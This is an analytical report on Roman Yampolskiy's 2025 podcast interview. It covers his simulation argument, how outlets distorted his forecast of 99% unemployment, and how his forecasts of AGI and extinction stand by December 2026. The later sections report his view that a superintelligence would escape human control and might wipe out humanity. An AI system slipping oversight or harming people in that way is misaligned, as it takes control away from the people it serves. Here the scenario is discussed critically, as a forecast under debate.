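The obvious reply is that "suman" is an artificial category, unlike "simulated". Weatherson answers that we normally learn more from evidence about natural categories than about artificial ones, so it would be odd if all of Rat's evidence were irrelevant to whether she is human. He also questions whether a human and a simulated person have the same evidence. Someone who sees a dagger may have better evidence than someone who hallucinates one, even if the experiences feel identical. He concludes that Rat may reasonably be confident that she is human, though she is not obliged to be. Bostrom (2005) replied to both points in *The simulation argument*.

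The toe example doesn't apply to Yampolskiy's version if the copies are exact, because then every copy of Bartlett has had the same unusual experiences. Bostrom calls this the easiest case for indifference. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects a similar principle even in this case, partly because he thinks such principles confuse uncertainty with risk, treating unknown odds as known. But he would permit each of a billion and one identical people to believe they were human, and if they all did, a billion of them would be wrong.

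But Yampolskiy probably could not make exact copies. A recording of the interview preserves what Bartlett said but not what he remembered or felt. A future programmer would have to invent the rest, so the copies would be people somewhat like Bartlett having roughly the same conversation.

### Minds and computing power

Bostrom, like Yampolskiy, assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, though he admits that not everyone accepts this. He needs only a fairly modest version of the assumption, in which copying a brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would produce experience.

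Godfrey-Smith (2023) questions whether minds are independent of what they are made of, and notes that the answer affects what hardware a simulation would need. If ordinary computers cannot produce experience, a billion simulated Bartletts would experience nothing, and Bartlett could conclude from his own experiences that he is not one of them. Yampolskiy's scenario requires machine consciousness, so anyone who gives machine consciousness a 50% chance cannot consistently give the scenario more than 50%.

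Yampolskiy's paper also describes partial simulations, in which real people enter a virtual world, as they do with a headset. These simulations don't require conscious programs, but each copy would need a real participant, so simulated people could not outnumber real ones as easily.

Computing power is less of an obstacle if Bostrom's estimates are right. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that simulating all of human mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate that history using less than a millionth of its power for one second.

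On the same figures, simulating the brains of two people talking for ninety minutes would take between about 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, that computer could simulate the minds in a billion such interviews in 12 days to 34 years. Nobody has built such a machine, and the estimate excludes the computing needed to simulate the studio.

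The estimates depend on how much detail a simulation needs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) says that a physically exact simulation of one brain would require the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings. That would be a serious problem if the simulation had to be exact, but Bostrom's argument requires only the detail that matters to experience. Nobody yet knows how much detail that is.

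The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that physical limits make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies in the FAQ that Vazza assumes a comprehensive simulation, whereas simulators could fill in details only when somebody looked, as video games do, and edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. Kipping adds that the physics we observe may itself be part of the simulation and tell us little about the world outside. Yampolskiy cannot use Kipping's answer to defend his own promise to run simulations, because he proposes to run them in this world, under its physics.

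*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further and calls the simulation hypothesis logically impossible. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, so no computer could reproduce the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers that this confuses what people can prove with what a computer can run. A computer can run a program even if nobody can prove whether it will ever stop. The argument would rule out a simulation only if nature performed computations that no ordinary computer can, and there is no evidence that it does. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't address whether the resources needed for a simulation would be practical.

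### Gods, morals and daily life

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that the simulation hypothesis resembles religion because, in both, a superior being made a world that is not the ultimate one. His paper suggests that if somebody had once explained the simulation to a technologically primitive people, generations of retelling could have turned the explanation into religious myth. But people who imagine a creator would naturally make it powerful and intelligent, whether or not they live in a simulation. Bostrom draws similar analogies, but stresses that simulators would be natural beings with limited powers and that the hypothesis neither implies nor excludes a God.

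Yampolskiy inferred from the suffering in the world that the simulators are brilliant but have poor morals. His argument is a version of the problem of evil, with a programmer in place of God. Bostrom is less sure that creating a world like ours would be wrong, since we generally think it good that humanity exists. But if Yampolskiy is right, a civilisation with better morals might refuse to run such simulations, which would make Bostrom's second possibility more likely and p smaller.

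On how to live in a simulation, Yampolskiy cited the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to be interesting. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) reasons that simulators may be watching for entertainment and may switch off whatever bores them. He therefore advises people who might be in a simulation to try to be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep the famous people around them happy. He also advises them to live more for today and care less about others if the simulation may end soon and distant people may be crude fakes. This advice depends on what simulators want, which Hanson guesses from the simulations people make now. Bostrom considers these points weak and partly outweighed by others, and recommends "brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep" and being kind.

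Yampolskiy concluded that living in a simulation changes almost nothing. He said that pain still hurts and love still matters, and that the main difference for him is his curiosity about what lies outside. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less curious, and says in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that if he could never detect the simulation even in principle, he might add it to his list of worries at number 4,385.

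Carrying on as before is sensible if the simulation is a whole world with a long future. It makes less sense if the simulation is one of the billion copies of an interview, which would presumably stop when the interview did. Someone nearly certain of being in one of those copies would have little reason to plan for anything afterwards.

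## After the interview: clips, criticism and the forecasts up to December 2026

The Diary Of A CEO put "The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030" in the episode's title, but Yampolskiy never listed five jobs. He mentioned a rich person's human accountant and handmade goods. He also wondered whether anyone would pay you for knowing what ice cream tastes like to you, and thought they probably wouldn't.

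### The trailer and the headlines

The trailer reorders Yampolskiy's jobs forecast and omits his qualification that automation might not happen in practice. According to Sozai's transcript, he gave the 99% figure first, then made that qualification, brought up the video phones, and said, without giving a date, that the capability to replace most people would come very quickly. The trailer puts this last statement first, preceded by "In 2 years", and follows it with the 99% figure and "in 5 years".

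The two-year date is close to his forecast of AGI by 2027, so it does not misstate his view of the technology. But the trailer sounds as if he is describing two stages of one collapse, whereas in the conversation he was conceding that people might keep their jobs much longer, even though the capability was coming soon.

Reporters who used the full conversation could restore the qualification that a technology can exist without anyone using it. LADbible, a British entertainment site, did so on the day of release in *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030* (Nair, 2025). Nair also repeats the example of the video phones, but both come at the very end of the article, long after the 99% figure.

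Fortune followed on 9 September with *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025). The article quotes the forecast at length but stops at "anything else can be fully automated", just before Yampolskiy's sentence about practice. The phrase in the headline comes from a different part of the interview, where he said self-driving cars were already replacing drivers, so whether it was possible was "not even a question". He thought people in other occupations were fooling themselves in the same way, but most of those occupations did not yet have a working replacement. Burleigh also presents the 60 to 80 free hours a week as a benefit, though Yampolskiy had called free time the hard problem.

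Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* also leaves out the qualification, and adds that Yampolskiy puts the probability of AI ending humanity at 99.999999%. That number came from outside the interview. When Bartlett asked him how likely a catastrophe was, he replied that nobody could say for sure.

One later article has the opposite fault, a careful text under a careless headline. IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'* quotes the qualification and says the warning is about capability rather than a fixed deadline, but the rest of its headline says that readers' jobs have five years left. The article also lists occupations that might survive, including therapists, AI regulators and people who explain AI to businesses. Yampolskiy had named none of these. Northeast Herald's *99% of jobs could disappear by 2027, AI expert warns* lists the promised five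 types of job, again including therapists, and moves the job losses up to 2027, the year he gave for AGI. The therapists seem to come from his remark about ice cream, his example of knowledge that hardly anyone would buy.

It is hard to say how many people saw any of this. Holistic News' *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* asks why the interview moved people worldwide, which suggests a large audience but does not measure it. Even a count of views would not show how many people watched past the trailer. The programme evidently thought the jobs passage had lasting appeal, since it released a 37-minute extract on 22 May 2026 as The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026). The new title is a question about whether AI will "Really Take All Jobs", and the description refers to jobs that AI "might" replace. Both are closer to what Yampolskiy said than the original title was.

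### What he said in later interviews

Yampolskiy's forecast barely changed over the following year. In September 2025 he expected AGI by 2027 and superintelligence almost immediately afterwards. On 1 September 2026, Nate Hagens asked him on The Great Simplification about the odds that somebody would build general superintelligence, and Yampolskiy said the laboratories would get there "probably next year". Ten minutes later he was more cautious, saying that AI could start improving itself around 2027 but that he did not know how long the process would take.

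Yampolskiy had told Bartlett that the 2027 date came partly from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to the show notes for Silicon Valley Girl's *No One Is Ready for What's Coming in 2 Years* (2026), an interview from April, the markets' date for AGI had moved from 2045 to between 2028 and 2030. That is much closer to his date, but still later than the one he had attributed to the markets seven months earlier. Definitions of AGI vary between markets, so he may have had an easier one in mind.

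His view of the jobs forecast changed more. He told Hagens that a world in which machines do all the work is "one of the best outcomes", because people would still be alive. He doubted that people could have both free labour and a superintelligence under control. In his view, either they would not build one, and AI would remain a set of tools that make workers more productive, or they would build one and lose control of it.

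This leaves few scenarios in which unemployment reaches 99%. If AI remains a tool, most people still have jobs, and if a superintelligence kills everyone, there is no workforce. The forecast requires several years in which AI can do nearly every job but either has not yet become an uncontrollable superintelligence or has become one and left people alone. Yampolskiy expects almost no gap between AGI and superintelligence, so his timetable makes such a period unlikely.

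He also seemed less troubled by idleness. He told Hagens that retired people already live without work on a guaranteed income, and that they socialise and go fishing. He expected virtual worlds to offer much more, and said he did not think people would be bored.

### The extinction percentages

The figures for extinction vary widely. *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a blog's summary of his interview with the podcaster Jack Neel, gives 99.99%. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* (June 2026) and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (October 2026) both give 99.9%. A 99.9% risk leaves a one in 1,000 chance of survival, which is 100,000 times higher than the one in 100 million left by the figure in Windows Central.

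The two figures also measure different things. The 99.99% is the chance of extinction once somebody creates a superintelligence. The October figure is the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century, so it also depends on whether somebody creates one. Taken literally, it means the permanent ban Yampolskiy wants has at most one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Yet he told Hagens that he saw positive signs, including laboratory leaders who might be open to a pause.

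He probably doesn't mean the numbers literally. When Hagens asked whether he had changed his 99%, he said that it "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the individual nines do not correspond to any property of a model. The percentage therefore adds nothing to his argument about control. It also combines the claim that people would lose control with the claim that they would then die. He told Hagens that once people lost control, their deaths would be "a question of time", but his 2020 paper had allowed that losing control need not end in catastrophe.

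### Critics and rival forecasters

Few people have answered the episode by name. *How the development of AGI will dramatically influence the labour markets* (2025), a reply that came from the Rotterdam School of Management within a week, cites the 99% forecast and objects that a technology is not fully implemented as soon as it exists, since the internet took years to reshape the world. It predicts that the delay will give governments time to set limits and workers time to educate themselves. Yampolskiy had made the point about delay himself. The disagreement is over education, because time to retrain is useful only if some job remains that AI cannot do.

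Other critics have attacked similar forecasts without mentioning Yampolskiy. In May 2026 Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, told people not to listen to chief executives about job losses, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) sets these remarks beside the predictions of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, though LeCun names nobody in the quoted remarks. The charge of self-interest doesn't fit Yampolskiy well, because he wants governments to ban the product, although he does have books and a podcast to promote.

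LeCun's other argument does apply to Yampolskiy. LeCun said that AI is "just another set of tools" and no different in kind from earlier technological revolutions. Yampolskiy denies this when he calls AI a worker, but neither man's assertion settles the question.

In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that an executive's forecast about jobs works as a command, because companies that believe it buy the product and reorganise around it, which makes the forecast come true. Yampolskiy hopes instead that the laboratories will believe his warning about superintelligence and stop building it, so that his forecast fails. But an employer who heard only his forecast of 99% unemployment might well respond as Véliz fears and automate sooner.

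Amodei's estimate is far lower than Yampolskiy's. Burleigh reports it as the loss of half of white-collar roles within five years, with unemployment of up to 20%, while Angelo limits the loss to entry-level white-collar work. In the US labour force of August 2025, 20% would be about 34 million people, compared with 169 million for Yampolskiy's 99%. Ma (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to improve enough in 2026 to "replace many other jobs". Hinton gave no unemployment rate. All three men expect AI to do much more of people's work, but neither Amodei's estimate nor Hinton's prediction supports the figure of 99%.

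### Where the forecasts stand

None of Yampolskiy's main deadlines has passed. The table separates his forecasts about what machines will be able to do from those about employment.

| Forecast of September 2025 | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AGI | 2027 | Not yet due; on course by one expert's forecast |
| Capability: robots that compete with people in every physical job | 2030 | Not yet due; much still to do |
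| Employment: no more human work in designing AI agents | September 2026 to September 2027 | Not yet due at the later date |
| Employment: 99% unemployment | 2030 | Off course |
| Employment: a gradual rise in unemployment | About 2045 | Not yet due |

At least one researcher expects more than AGI by Yampolskiy's date. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. He also sees a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert.

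Ege Erdil, the other researcher in the debate, expects a longer wait and puts that chance at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a decade later than Yampolskiy's date for machines that can do nearly every job. AGI could still arrive in 2027 under Erdil's forecast, because full automation requires much more than AGI.

Progress in mathematics gives some reason to take the early dates seriously. Yampolskiy told Bartlett that language models had struggled to multiply three-digit numbers three years earlier, but by 2025 were winning mathematics competitions and helping with proofs. Proofs are easier to check than most office work, though, so progress elsewhere may be slower. Yampolskiy also based his 2027 date partly on predictions by the heads of AI laboratories, who have the vested interest LeCun described.

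Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If that is right, robots would have to progress from laundry to plumbing in about three years to meet Yampolskiy's forecast. Plumbing is harder because it involves cramped spaces and old pipes that differ from one house to the next. Robots would also have to become cheap and numerous before they could replace many plumbers.

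Employment has changed much less than AI capability. If US unemployment had risen at an even pace toward the level literally forecast, it would have gone from 4.3% in August 2025 to about 14% by March 2026. Angelo reports that the rate among people aged 20 to 24, which is normally well above the national rate, was 6.4% that month, down from 9.2% in September. The fall may be partly seasonal, and some young people may have stopped looking for work, but the rate would be rising if employment were starting to collapse. Angelo also cites a ZipRecruiter finding that 77% of the class of 2025 found a job within three months of graduating, up from 63.3% a year earlier.

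Other signs are worse. According to the Silicon Valley Girl show notes, co-op placements, which are paid work periods within a degree, fell by 28% in Yampolskiy's own computer science department. The figure covers only one department and does not show whether AI was the cause. Angelo reports that some technology companies have laid off workers in 2026 and blamed AI, though sceptics suspect that AI was an excuse.

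White-collar work shows the same gap between capability and employment. Angelo cites research by Anthropic that found its AI could theoretically do the tasks involved in law, finance, management and other office jobs, yet the mass job losses people feared had not happened by May 2026. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, according to IBTimes UK. His forecast is about what AI can do, and even if it proves right, employers would still have to decide whether to hand over the work.

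Yampolskiy expected the large job losses to follow AGI, so he could fairly answer that the process he described has not started yet. But waiting for AGI leaves less time for those losses to happen. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and employment had held steady until then, the United States would have to lose about 4.9 million jobs a month to reach 99% unemployment by September 2030, well above the loss in March 2020, when the pandemic closures began.
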